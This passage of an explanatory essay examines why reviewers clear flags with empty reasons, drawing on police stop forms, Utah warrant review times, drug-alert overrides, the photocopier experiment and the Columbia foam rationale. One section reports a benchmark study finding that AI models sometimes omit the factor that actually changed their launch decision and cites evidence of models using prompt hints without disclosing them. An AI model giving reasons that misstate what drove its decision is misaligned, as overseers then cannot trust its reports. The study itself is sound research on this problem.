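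It is hard to prove that any particular tick in the high-crime-area box was false. Nobody had defined a high-crime area, so an officer could apply a low standard and still be sincere. Police also choose where to stop people, and a quiet census area may contain one bad corner where most of the stops take place. But neither point explains why the box was such a poor guide to whether the suspect was doing anything wrong. When Grunwald and Fagan compared stops with the same other grounds, officers who ticked the box were less likely to make an arrest or find a weapon, and no more likely to find other contraband. The researchers suggest that officers may have used the box to help justify their weakest stops.

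That is an inference about motive, and the data can support it only indirectly. Officers filled in the form after the stop, so it may show how they would defend the decision rather than what they were thinking when they made it. Fagan had also been an expert witness for people who sued the city over its stops. It is safer to conclude that a tick was weak evidence for a supervisor, because it appeared to describe the place but mostly reflected which officer filled in the form.

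### Reasons given by AI models

An AI reviewer can write a specific reason for every flag with almost no effort. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether such reasons match what the models do. Its benchmark covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In each scenario, the model plays a professional with a system to launch, such as a clinical director with an emergency triage assistant. It first decides whether to inspect safety evidence or launch without it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing. A model that inspects receives a finding, then decides whether to halt, proceed, or launch with a partial fix. Proceeding is much like clearing a flag after reading the log, and launching without inspecting is like clearing it unread. Tafveez varied the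 probability of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and the way the prompt presented the evidence. These variations produced 900 scenarios across five professional settings, and each model completed each one five times.

The models had to state each decision before giving three to five sentences of reasoning, so the visible reasons could not have influenced the decision. Another language model then sorted the reasons into categories and labelled 98–99% of the reasons for proceeding as "rationalization".

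The 98–99% figure is weak evidence of how often the models deceived anyone. Tafveez cautions that the label also covers accurate reasoning, because it applies to any reason that disputes or plays down the finding, even if the finding deserves it. In one example, o3 proceeded because the report had found only a mislabelled setting that affected no users. This was correct, and the benchmark's scoring treated proceeding as the right choice. Decisions to proceed clustered on harmless findings like this one. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. On a sample of reasons given after inspection, two human coders disagreed with each other about 18% of the time, and one of them disagreed with the model's label about 32% of the time.

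A second experiment gives better evidence because it tests the reasons against behaviour. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one element of the scenario, and ran it again. If the model now inspected, the changed element could change its decision. The new reasons could then be checked to see whether they mentioned that element.

| Change to the scenario | Decisions that switched to inspecting | New reasons that mentioned the change |
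|---|---|---|
| Inspection made free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Possible problem made more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Probability of a problem raised to 70% | 9–30% in three models, 66% in Opus 4.8 | 92–97% in Sonnet 4.6 |
| Vague background records replaced by a named report that might exist | 48–80% | 20–68% |

The models' reasons reflected the influence of cost and severity fairly well. When the probability increased, however, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its new reasons but changed only 30% of its decisions. Opus 4.8 was the exception, reversing about two-thirds of its decisions after the same increase. With the named report, the new wording changed about half to four-fifths of the decisions, but the models often left it out of their reasons.

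Mentioning a factor that doesn't change the decision is not always misleading. Suppose that any problem the model misses will make the launch fail and lose 150 points. If the model inspects and finds the problem, it can halt and score zero instead, so inspecting is worth 150*p* points, where *p* is the probability of a problem. Inspecting uses 30 points, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 20%. A model that weighed the odds would skip the inspection at 10% and inspect at 70%. But if the only possible problem is a mislabelled setting, inspecting is not worth 30 points at any probability. The models skipped inspection most often when the prompt described harmless problems, so some of the unchanged decisions were probably of this kind. In those cases, a model could mention the higher probability and rightly dismiss it.

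This defence does not cover the named report, where the reason left out something that changed the decision. But the experiment has other weaknesses. Tafveez chose cases in which each change could plausibly matter, with at most 45 cases per model for any change, so the percentages show what can change a decision, not how often it does. Introducing the named report also required rewording the statements about probability and severity. A changed number is also easier to mention than a change of wording.

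Other researchers have found the same kind of omission. Tafveez cites *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that models use hints in their prompts without disclosing them. If an AI reviewer's prompt mentioned that earlier reviewers had cleared similar flags, the AI might clear this one for that reason but write a sound paragraph about timers instead.

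### Evidence from outside the record

Brandes built a false record to test whether it would be detected. The original described a dispute over how to label an item in a dataset, in which one person and one AI model disagreed with the final label. In the false version, the decision was unanimous and the note about remaining uncertainty was gone. This version passed all four automatic checks Brandes had written, and it gave a reader everything needed to understand and challenge the decision. Only the labelling platform's log, which the person who settled the dispute did not write, would have exposed it.

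Some untrue records can be identified from their text alone. Among the 25 platform statements that Brandes examined, one listed the content as not in German in one place and as German in another. In another statement, the platform admitted that its team did not know the date of the content and had copied in the date of the decision so that it could upload the form. A careful reader can catch contradictions and admissions like these, but a consistent record may still be false.

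Fidelity can therefore be tested only against something the reviewer did not write. The sources in these studies meet that standard to different degrees. New York's crime figures came from reports by the public, and the officers who ticked the box had little influence over them. An order for a blood test is also good evidence, because a prescriber could fake it only by ordering the test. The notes that seemed to justify the blank overrides are weaker evidence, since the same prescriber may have written them.

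It is harder to test whether the stated reason was the real one. With an AI model, somebody can change one fact and run the case again, as Tafveez did. Nobody can do that with a person who remembers the case. A system log may disprove a reviewer's claim to have read a file by showing that the reviewer never opened it. If the reviewer did open it, the contents may still have played no part in the decision. With people, the best evidence usually comes from many decisions together, as it did in New York, and it reveals little about any one of them.

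The second source also has to be one the reviewer cannot alter. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some of these cases were innocent, such as staff struggling with the technology. The paper lists falsified records among the possible responses to record-keeping rules, but the clearest account from a respondent was of people who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An auditor who compared a stated reason with those records during the audit could have found that they agreed. A change history that staff could not edit would have shown both changes.

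## Why reviewers write empty reasons

A stock phrase is usually the easiest way for a reviewer to clear a flag. Opening the log, finding the document that settles the matter and describing it might take a quarter of an hour, while typing "isolated reading" takes a few seconds. But someone may check the reason and object to it, or the anomaly may be real and the reviewer may be blamed.

A simple inequality describes the choice. Let *c* be the cost of investigating a flag properly, *a* the chance that somebody checks the reason and objects, and *F* the penalty if they do. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is real, and *L* what a missed anomaly would cost the reviewer personally. A stock reason pays when

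*c* > *aF* + *pL*

Suppose that one flag in 200 is real and that investigating a flag takes 15 minutes, which a reviewer can save by clearing it with a stock phrase. Auditors check one cleared flag in 100, and a reviewer caught with an empty reason has to spend two hours redoing work, so the expected loss from audits is 1.2 minutes. A missed anomaly leads to an inquiry that the reviewer would give up 20 hours to avoid, which adds an expected loss of 6 minutes. By using the stock phrase, the reviewer therefore saves 15 minutes and expects to lose the equivalent of 7.2.

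The organisation would rather the reviewer opened the log. If a missed fault wastes ten times as much time for the organisation as for the reviewer, each unopened flag loses the organisation an average of 60 minutes, four times as long as investigating takes. The reviewer saves the time an investigation would take, while other people bear most of the loss.

Changing one number at a time shows how the conditions of the job affect the choice:

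| Situation | Cost of investigating | Expected penalty | Reviewer's expected loss from a miss | Cheaper for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 1 flag in 200 is real | 15 | 1.2 | 6 | Stock reason |
| The queue doubles but the number of audits stays the same | 15 | 0.6 | 6 | Stock reason |
| Only 1 flag in 2,000 is real | 15 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Stock reason |
| The reviewer has a target of 80 flags a day | 21 | 1.2 | 6 | Stock reason |
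| 1 flag in 50 is real | 15 | 1.2 | 24 | Investigating |

The target discourages investigation because 80 flags in an eight-hour day leaves six minutes for each. A 15-minute investigation puts the reviewer one and a half flags behind, and the table counts the resulting trouble with a manager as four minutes per missing flag. High volume, a low base rate and output targets all encourage reviewers to use the stock phrase, and many review jobs have all three.

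A low base rate also affects what reviewers learn from experience. Someone who conscientiously investigates 100 flags has about a 61% chance of finding nothing real, and after that will reasonably expect nothing from the next one.

The term *c* covers the effort of both looking and writing, and a reviewer may look without writing down what they found. Typing the decisive fact takes perhaps a minute once the log is open, but the reviewer gains nothing by doing it if nobody reads the reasons. This may be why the charts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* so often contained a possible justification for an override whose reason was left blank. An empty reason is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer failed to look.

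Some evidence on the effect of volume comes from warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 such alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode 70% on average. This difference does not prove that volume made the busy prescribers override more, because the warnings may have mattered less for their patients. Better judgment does not seem to explain the difference, since reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, and the figure was slightly lower for those who overrode most.

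### Three minutes for a search warrant

Search warrants in Utah provide unusually detailed data on how long reviewers spend. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone submits a sworn statement (an affidavit) explaining why there is "probable cause" to expect evidence of a crime. A judge reads it on a screen and approves or denies the search. Approving a search differs from dismissing a warning, but like clearing a flag, it is the routine answer and usually ends the scrutiny. Utah judges click a green thumbs-up to approve a warrant and give a reason when they deny one, whereas the flag rule requires a reason for the routine answer.

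Utah's warrant system records when a judge opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these times to analyse 33,465 reviews by about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less.

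To work out whether judges had read the affidavits, the researchers compared these times with each affidavit's word count. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would finish in about four minutes. Judges are practised readers, so the researchers also tried speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute, but many approvals were too quick even at the fastest speed. They concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved. The recorded times include any interruptions, so the actual reading times were, if anything, shorter.

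They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A few reviews that lasted many hours can hide a relationship among the ordinary ones, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute of review, which is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for particular words.

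Judges and academics who saw early results suggested innocent explanations, and the researchers tested several of them:

- Drunk-driving warrants are short and urgent. Leaving them out raised the median approval time from 2:50 to 3:11.
- Judges may reread a corrected application quickly. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds.
- Officers often submit near-copies for several suspects in one case. Leaving out affidavits that closely resembled others lowered the median slightly.
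- Judges may skip the standard wording and the officer's credentials. The median affidavit had only 465 words of facts, but the time judges spent was no more closely related to that count.

The last explanation is stronger than the researchers allow. An average reader could read 465 words in just under two minutes, so a judge who took the median time could have read all the facts and had almost a minute left to think. The study provides good evidence that judges often leave parts of affidavits unread, but weaker evidence that the typical judge misses the facts.

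The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, and the median time was 43 seconds. These affidavits were about as long as the rest, with a median of 438 words of facts, so reading the facts alone would have required more than 600 words a minute. Some judges may have recently read a similar affidavit, since 37% of these were almost identical to another one. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search for which the officer had written nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification.

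In another case, an officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes on the form. The judge approved the application in 39 seconds, and the warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner. The error probably did no harm, but as written the warrant covered anybody's rose gold iPhone. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approvals and found several with very little support, although they had expected most to be justified. They acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take or what share of applications deserves approval.

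### The judiciary's reply

In April 2026, the Utah judiciary objected to the study in a statement. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the courts had identified inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, but the researchers chose not to make the suggested corrections. The judiciary's own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

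That average does not contradict a median of three minutes. A few very long reviews, including some that a judge opened and then left, can raise the average a lot without changing the median. The study's own average was almost 23 minutes, and it fell to about nine after the researchers removed 17 reviews longer than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) reported the same pattern in an earlier year of state data, when judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three minutes but the average was about eight. To rebut the main finding, the judiciary would need to show that the median is wrong.

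The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement quoted by KSL gives no details of the errors. The researchers had investigated one possible fault. Some judges reported that the software threw them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock and made a long review look short. The researchers found no sign of this, but they admit that their version of the data would probably not have shown it.

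### Who pays for a careless approval

The inequality fits the judges' position fairly well. The judge on call reviews warrants alongside many other urgent duties, and requests can arrive in the middle of the night. As de Figueiredo and colleagues note, judges are unlikely to hear whether a search found anything. Lawyers seldom challenge the warrants later, and judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had seen two such motions in six years. When police search an innocent person's home and find nothing, that person bears much of the harm of the bad approval but will probably never appear in court to complain.

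Judges probably don't calculate all this consciously. "Nobody wants to be a rubber stamp," said Blanch, who estimated that his own reviews take five to ten minutes. The judges who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend. The inequality leaves out professional pride, which surely makes some people investigate even when the effort isn't worth it to them, though pride helps less when people believe they are already being careful.

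Nor do all judges respond to the same conditions in the same way. Within one district, the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, carried a review judging that other American jurisdictions probably share Utah's shortcomings. That is plausible, since the incentives are similar elsewhere, but the study measured only Utah. (Incentives like these may matter for machines too. The AI models in Tafveez's benchmark often switched to inspecting the safety evidence once inspection was free.)

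### When having to explain improves judgment

The flag rule is based on the assumption that people think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, with mixed results. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can reduce or amplify biases in judgment.

How people think when they have to justify an opinion depends a good deal on what they know about their audience. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, describes experiments from 1983 in which people expected to justify their opinions to a listener. Those who knew that the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the listener's views kept their own positions but thought about them in more complex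 ways. They seemed to anticipate objections from different critics, which Tetlock called "preemptive self-criticism".

Tetlock's explanation was that people avoid mental effort when they can. Giving an answer they know the audience will accept is easier than weighing the evidence. A reviewer who clears flags every day learns which wording passes without having to learn anything about valves, because the software accepts any filled box and the next layer has never sent "isolated reading" back.

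In an experiment with evidence from a murder trial, people relied less on their preconceptions only if they learned before seeing the evidence, not after, that they would have to explain themselves. The flag rule formally meets this condition, because reviewers know about the reason field in advance. But a reviewer who decides at a glance and then turns to the field will probably look for wording that supports the decision.

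Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. Taking longer usually goes with more effort, but it does not guarantee a better decision.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and professionals may respond differently. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave professional regulators and students a judgment task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision time and their recall of the information, and they did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. This is encouraging for the flag rule, but a reviewer clearing the two-hundredth flag of the week falls further behind with every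 extra minute of thought, and may already know that nobody will ask about the result.

### The case for stock wording

Stock wording has advantages, most obviously that it saves time. If a specific reason takes two minutes to write and 199 flags in 200 are harmless, reviewers spend more than six and a half hours explaining harmless flags for every real one. They could use some of that time to investigate.

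Templates can also bring more decisions under review. Utah introduced electronic warrants in 2008, after its supreme court upheld a warrantless search in a drunk-driving case. Alcohol disappears from the blood within hours, and an officer could spend those hours travelling to a judge for a signature. Now the officer picks a template with the standard language, adds the facts, and sends it to the judge on call. The general form contains 188 words of boilerplate, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. A partly standard affidavit that a judge reads for two minutes may protect a driver better than a rule that lets officers skip the judge because the paperwork takes too long.

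Fixed wording also helps with consistency. If reviewers use the same phrase for the same situation, a supervisor can count how often each situation arises and notice when one reviewer's pattern differs from the others'. Alsaidan and colleagues could tally the reasons for four million Saudi overrides only because doctors had chosen them from a menu. The benefit is small if the phrases mean nothing, as was the case for most of the reasons those doctors chose.

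Defenders of templates can also point out that the decision behind a stock phrase is often correct. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), an entry on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study by Nanji, Seger and colleagues of three years of drug alerts at one hospital. Clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

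The average varies widely by type of alert, however. Nanji and colleagues found that 98% of overrides were appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug or dose because of the patient's kidneys and 26.4% for similar alerts based on age. A stock phrase does little damage for duplicate-drug alerts, because a reader who assumes that the override was appropriate will usually be right, but the same assumption would nearly always be wrong for kidney alerts.

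An organisation could therefore allow templates for some kinds of flags and forbid them for others, but it would have to measure its own error rates first. AHRQ PSNet notes that the older, home-made software at Nanji's hospital may not be typical. Allergy overrides were appropriate far less often in Riyadh than at Nanji's hospital, so a template policy copied from that hospital could have left many dangerous overrides in Riyadh without a useful explanation.

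### When the flag is at fault

Reviewers sometimes write empty reasons because the flag itself is bad. A student researcher reading doctors' comments on overridden alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed that some sounded furious. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether the anger was justified.

One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. Doctors replied "He is on beta blocker!", "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The last comment is an empty reason, but the doctors were right. Carvedilol is a beta blocker that the software had filed under a slightly different class, so the alert appeared for patients who were already taking one.

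Another alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent test. It also went off when the laboratory had entered words instead of a number, such as a note that the blood sample was spoiled. After the hospital group corrected the rule, the alert's weekly appearances fell from 977 to 474. A third alert prompted doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who were using it only as eye drops.

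The researchers examined the 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments, checking samples of those comments against the patients' records and the rules' logic. They classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as needing improvement, which together made up 27% of all active rules in the system. One alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked properly most of the time. But the researchers did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments, so they probably missed some faults.

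Irritation in doctors' comments was a better sign of a faulty rule than the number of comments. When the researchers ranked rules by how often doctors commented, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 expected from a random order. Ranking them by the share of comments with words or punctuation that showed irritation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier trained on sample comments found 17, but it took much more work to prepare. Partners now emails each day's comments to the staff who maintain the alerts, with the irritated ones highlighted.

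Milder comments can also point to bad flags. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. A common theme in the comments was that another doctor should deal with the matter. Such a comment may mean that the alert reached the wrong doctor, even though it looks like an appeal to authority. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify a new patient's medicines that appeared if a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The physician had no useful reason to give because the reminder came too early.

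Bad flags also affect whether the reviewer investigates good ones. Suppose the organisation repairs its rules for the queue where one flag in 200 is real, and removes three-fifths of the harmless flags. About one flag in 80 is now real, so the reviewer's expected loss from a miss rises from 6 minutes to about 15. Together with the small expected penalty, this is just enough to make investigating worthwhile, without new audits or punishments. The repair works only if it keeps the real flags, so somebody has to check each complaint against the evidence before changing a rule. Some complaints will be mistaken, like those of the intensive care doctors about interaction warnings.

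## How an empty reason passes through later layers

Suppose a first-layer reviewer has cleared the flag on valve 4417 as an "isolated reading". The second-layer reviewer could still open the log but has little cause to, because the filled-in reason field and the "cleared" status suggest that somebody has already investigated the reading. The second reviewer then decides only whether a colleague has dealt with the flag, not whether the valve is safe.

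The second reviewer also has to shorten what they receive, and so does everyone above them:

| Reader | What they receive about valve 4417 |
|---|---|
| First layer | The technician's log, with a closing time of 40 seconds |
| Second layer | "Valve 4417, 40 seconds. Cleared: isolated reading, not representative of the wider data." |
| Third layer | "One slow reading, reviewed and cleared." |
| Head of safety | "No open anomalies." |

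Each line fairly summarizes the one above it. But the reason disappears after the second layer, so the second reviewer is the last person who could notice that it was empty. Even if the first reviewer had given a good reason, naming the faulty timer and the retest, the third layer would still have read "reviewed and cleared".

### The photocopier experiment

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons is an experiment at a university photocopier in New York, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had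 more.

| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when any reason is given, and start listening to the reason when agreeing would take some effort.

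The groups were so small that the whole difference between giving an empty reason and giving no reason was five people, and the advantage of a real reason for large favours could be due to chance.

If the result is right, it is a problem for layered review. The size of a favour depended on how much it inconvenienced the person who agreed to it. Accepting "cleared" takes the next reader no effort, while objecting means opening the log and perhaps arguing with a colleague. So accepting the clearance may be a small favour for the reader even when the flag matters enormously to the people living near a pipeline.

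Another of their experiments used written messages, which are closer to a review record. The researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only to be returned to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, as did 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar format. That difference could be due to chance, and a busy secretary might reasonably assume that the sender had some purpose. Still, two-thirds of the secretaries returned a memo that had no other content and gave no reason for the request.

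The photocopier result has not replicated well. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copying machines and did not reproduce the original pattern. People agreed less often when the experimenter didn't want to wait than when the experimenter felt ill, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the 1978 paper more than 1,500 times, often without scepticism, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

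Folkes showed that people notice a bad reason, which is different from an empty one. Someone at the next layer would probably catch a reviewer who wrote "I didn't feel like opening the log." "Isolated reading" is safer for the reviewer because it contains nothing to object to.

### Empty explanations from software

More recent experiments have tested empty explanations for a computer's recommendations. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. A third of the people saw no explanations, a third saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

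Afterwards, two of the ten people given no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did.

These groups are tiny, and all the participants had a background in computing. One of the empty explanations also claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have responded to the claim itself and not just to the presence of an explanation. But the claim is circular in the same way as "physician approved override", and it was enough to make some people set aside a fact they knew about the case.

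A larger experiment compared how much people liked an explanation with how much it helped them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim a US state pension. After each practice question, one group received useful explanations, another received empty ones, and a third received none. All three groups then took a test without help. The group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, which did no better than the group given none. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

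An organisation may therefore learn very little by asking its second-layer reviewers whether the reasons they receive are satisfactory. It would do better to test whether the reviewers can use a reason, for example by asking them which document would prove it wrong.

Empty explanations do not always persuade people. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people shown meaningful pictures of how a program had classified an image differed in confidence from people shown meaningless ones. They also cite Liu, who found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human was behind the decision. If that holds for review records, boilerplate may be more persuasive under a colleague's name than under a program's.

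The status "cleared" may persuade people without any reason attached. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), 300 people rated how far they believed ten health claims, saw a verdict supposedly from an AI fact-checker, and could then change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. More than half of people moved towards the verdict even when it came with no explanation, and receiving a verdict often mattered more than the kind of explanation given. Deleting the boilerplate but keeping the word "cleared" might therefore change little. However, many of the participants knew little about the claims they were judging, so a valve engineer should be harder to sway.

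Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that AI judges, too, can become more confident after reading an explanation from a different case.

### Foam loss on flight STS-112

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, as described in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), shows how a weak reason can pass through several expert reviews.

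The shuttle was attached at launch to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam, because debris could damage the shuttle's fragile heat shield, but foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam over a fitting that joined the shuttle to the tank.

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after flight STS-112 launched, a piece about a foot long broke off this ramp. It hit a ring on one of the booster rockets and left a dent three inches deep in the insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly". That classification would have required a particular part of NASA to fix the problem before the next launch, or prove that it did not endanger the vehicle or crew. NASA had given the same classification to every earlier ramp loss it noticed.

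This time, the shuttle programme's control board, under programme manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation. It instead gave the team responsible for the tank an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy, which left the issue formally open but no longer able to stop a launch. The answer was due on 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after the following flight, STS-107.

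NASA held a Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented two slides about the foam. His rationale for flying was that foam had never caused dangerous damage, nothing about the ramp had changed, experienced people had built it, and the risk was the same as before. The headquarters safety office added an estimate that the ramp foam had a 99% chance of staying on. That calculation left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam come off. The Investigation Board later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

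Officials at the review objected to describing foam loss as "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the head of safety scrutinised the rationale and asked for a hazard assessment. The meeting eventually settled on the term "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a threat that was "known and understood", but nobody yet knew why the foam had come off. The review had changed the label without new evidence. Managers accepted the rationale, and officials signed the certificate for the flight.

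STS-113 returned safely. It had launched at night, however, and no camera recorded whether the ramp had lost foam again.

The reason did not appear at the next review. The readiness documents for STS-107 do not discuss the foam loss on STS-112, because programme rules required a discussion only for an In-Flight Anomaly, and the loss had been classified as an action. The downgrade also kept the loss out of NASA's main problem database, which included foam strikes only if somebody had declared them anomalies, so an engineer looking there for a trend would not have found it.

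Columbia launched as STS-107 on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the same ramp struck its left wing. Linda Ham chaired the mission's management team and had attended the control board's meeting and the STS-113 review. On 21 January, she told her team that she hoped the earlier rationale had been good. A colleague sent her the slides with the comment that "it kinda says that it will probably be all right". Ham read them and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Dittemore reminded her of Smelser's briefing and added that the matter was worth another look. Ham answered that she remembered and that "it was not good".

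Neither of them had questioned the rationale at the October review. The Investigation Board concluded that even during Columbia's flight, Ham was mostly concerned with whether the rationale would hold up for the next launch, STS-114. She had told the team that they could not do much about the foam during the current flight. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing from orbit. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

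The engineers' own warnings also shrank as they went up. According to the Investigation Board, a briefing on the possible damage took 40 minutes even after cuts, and then became a three-minute item at Ham's meeting. One of the slides for the longer briefing showed, in its last line, that the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces used to test the damage model. (The real figure was about 400.)

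### Why the rationale was circular

Smelser's slides looked much more specific than "reviewed and cleared". They gave numbers of flights, tanks and years of experience, but none of this showed what would happen if another piece came off.

| Point on the slides | Why it does not support flying |
|---|---|
| Foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights | Most of those flights had no known ramp loss |
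| The ramp's design and the process for making it had not changed | The design had changed; if it had not, the fault would have remained too |
| Everyone who built the ramps had over 20 years' experience | Those experienced workers had also built the ramp that failed |
| Another loss was no more and no less likely than before | A loss had just happened |
| The tank was safe, with no new concerns and no added risk | This restates the conclusion |

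The circularity is clearest in the history of the phrase "safety of flight". After a ramp loss in 1992, the tank project closed its anomaly on the ground that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Ten years later, Smelser's slides included, as background, the statement that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue. That statement repeated the shuttle programme's own classification, so the programme's earlier decisions to clear the flag had become the evidence for clearing it again.

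Each clearing therefore made the next look better supported, though the engineering knowledge behind it had hardly improved. The Investigation Board observed that the STS-113 review had simply restated earlier assessments of foam loss, and that repeating the same conclusions over time can turn a problem into a non-problem.

Past flights were some evidence of safety, but much weaker than the number 112 suggests. The relevant flights were the six on which the ramp had lost foam by then, and NASA had not noticed the loss on two of them. That record was compatible with a very high risk, because even if each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

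All this is easier to see after an accident. The Investigation Board studied this rationale because a shuttle was lost, and NASA must have cleared many other anomalies on similar grounds without harm. Its managers were also under pressure to keep construction of the International Space Station on schedule, so the wording of the slides was only part of the explanation. But even without hindsight, anyone at the October review could have seen the faults in the table and asked why the workers' experience mattered when their last ramp had fallen apart.

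### How many real flags survive five layers

As in the earlier example with three layers, suppose that each layer wrongly clears 10% of the real flags that reach it and that a cleared flag never comes back. The share that survives *n* layers is 0.9ⁿ:

| Layers passed | Real flags still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 59% |

If each reviewer keeps nine out of ten real flags, five reviewers in a row will lose about 41 of every 100. Another layer of review would lose more, because under these rules a layer can remove a flag but cannot restore one.

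Now suppose that a cleared flag keeps travelling. The original observation and the reviewer's exact words go up with it, and any later layer can reopen it. Let *r* be the chance that a layer reopens a wrongly cleared flag. If *S* is the share of real flags open before a layer, the share open after it is

0.9*S* + *r*(1 − *S*)

If there are 100 real flags and *r* is 50%, the first layer wrongly clears 10 and leaves 90 open. The second wrongly clears 9 of those 90 but reopens 5 of the 10, which leaves 86 open. The third leaves about 84 open, and after that the number barely changes. The head of safety can then reopen half of the flags that are still wrongly cleared.

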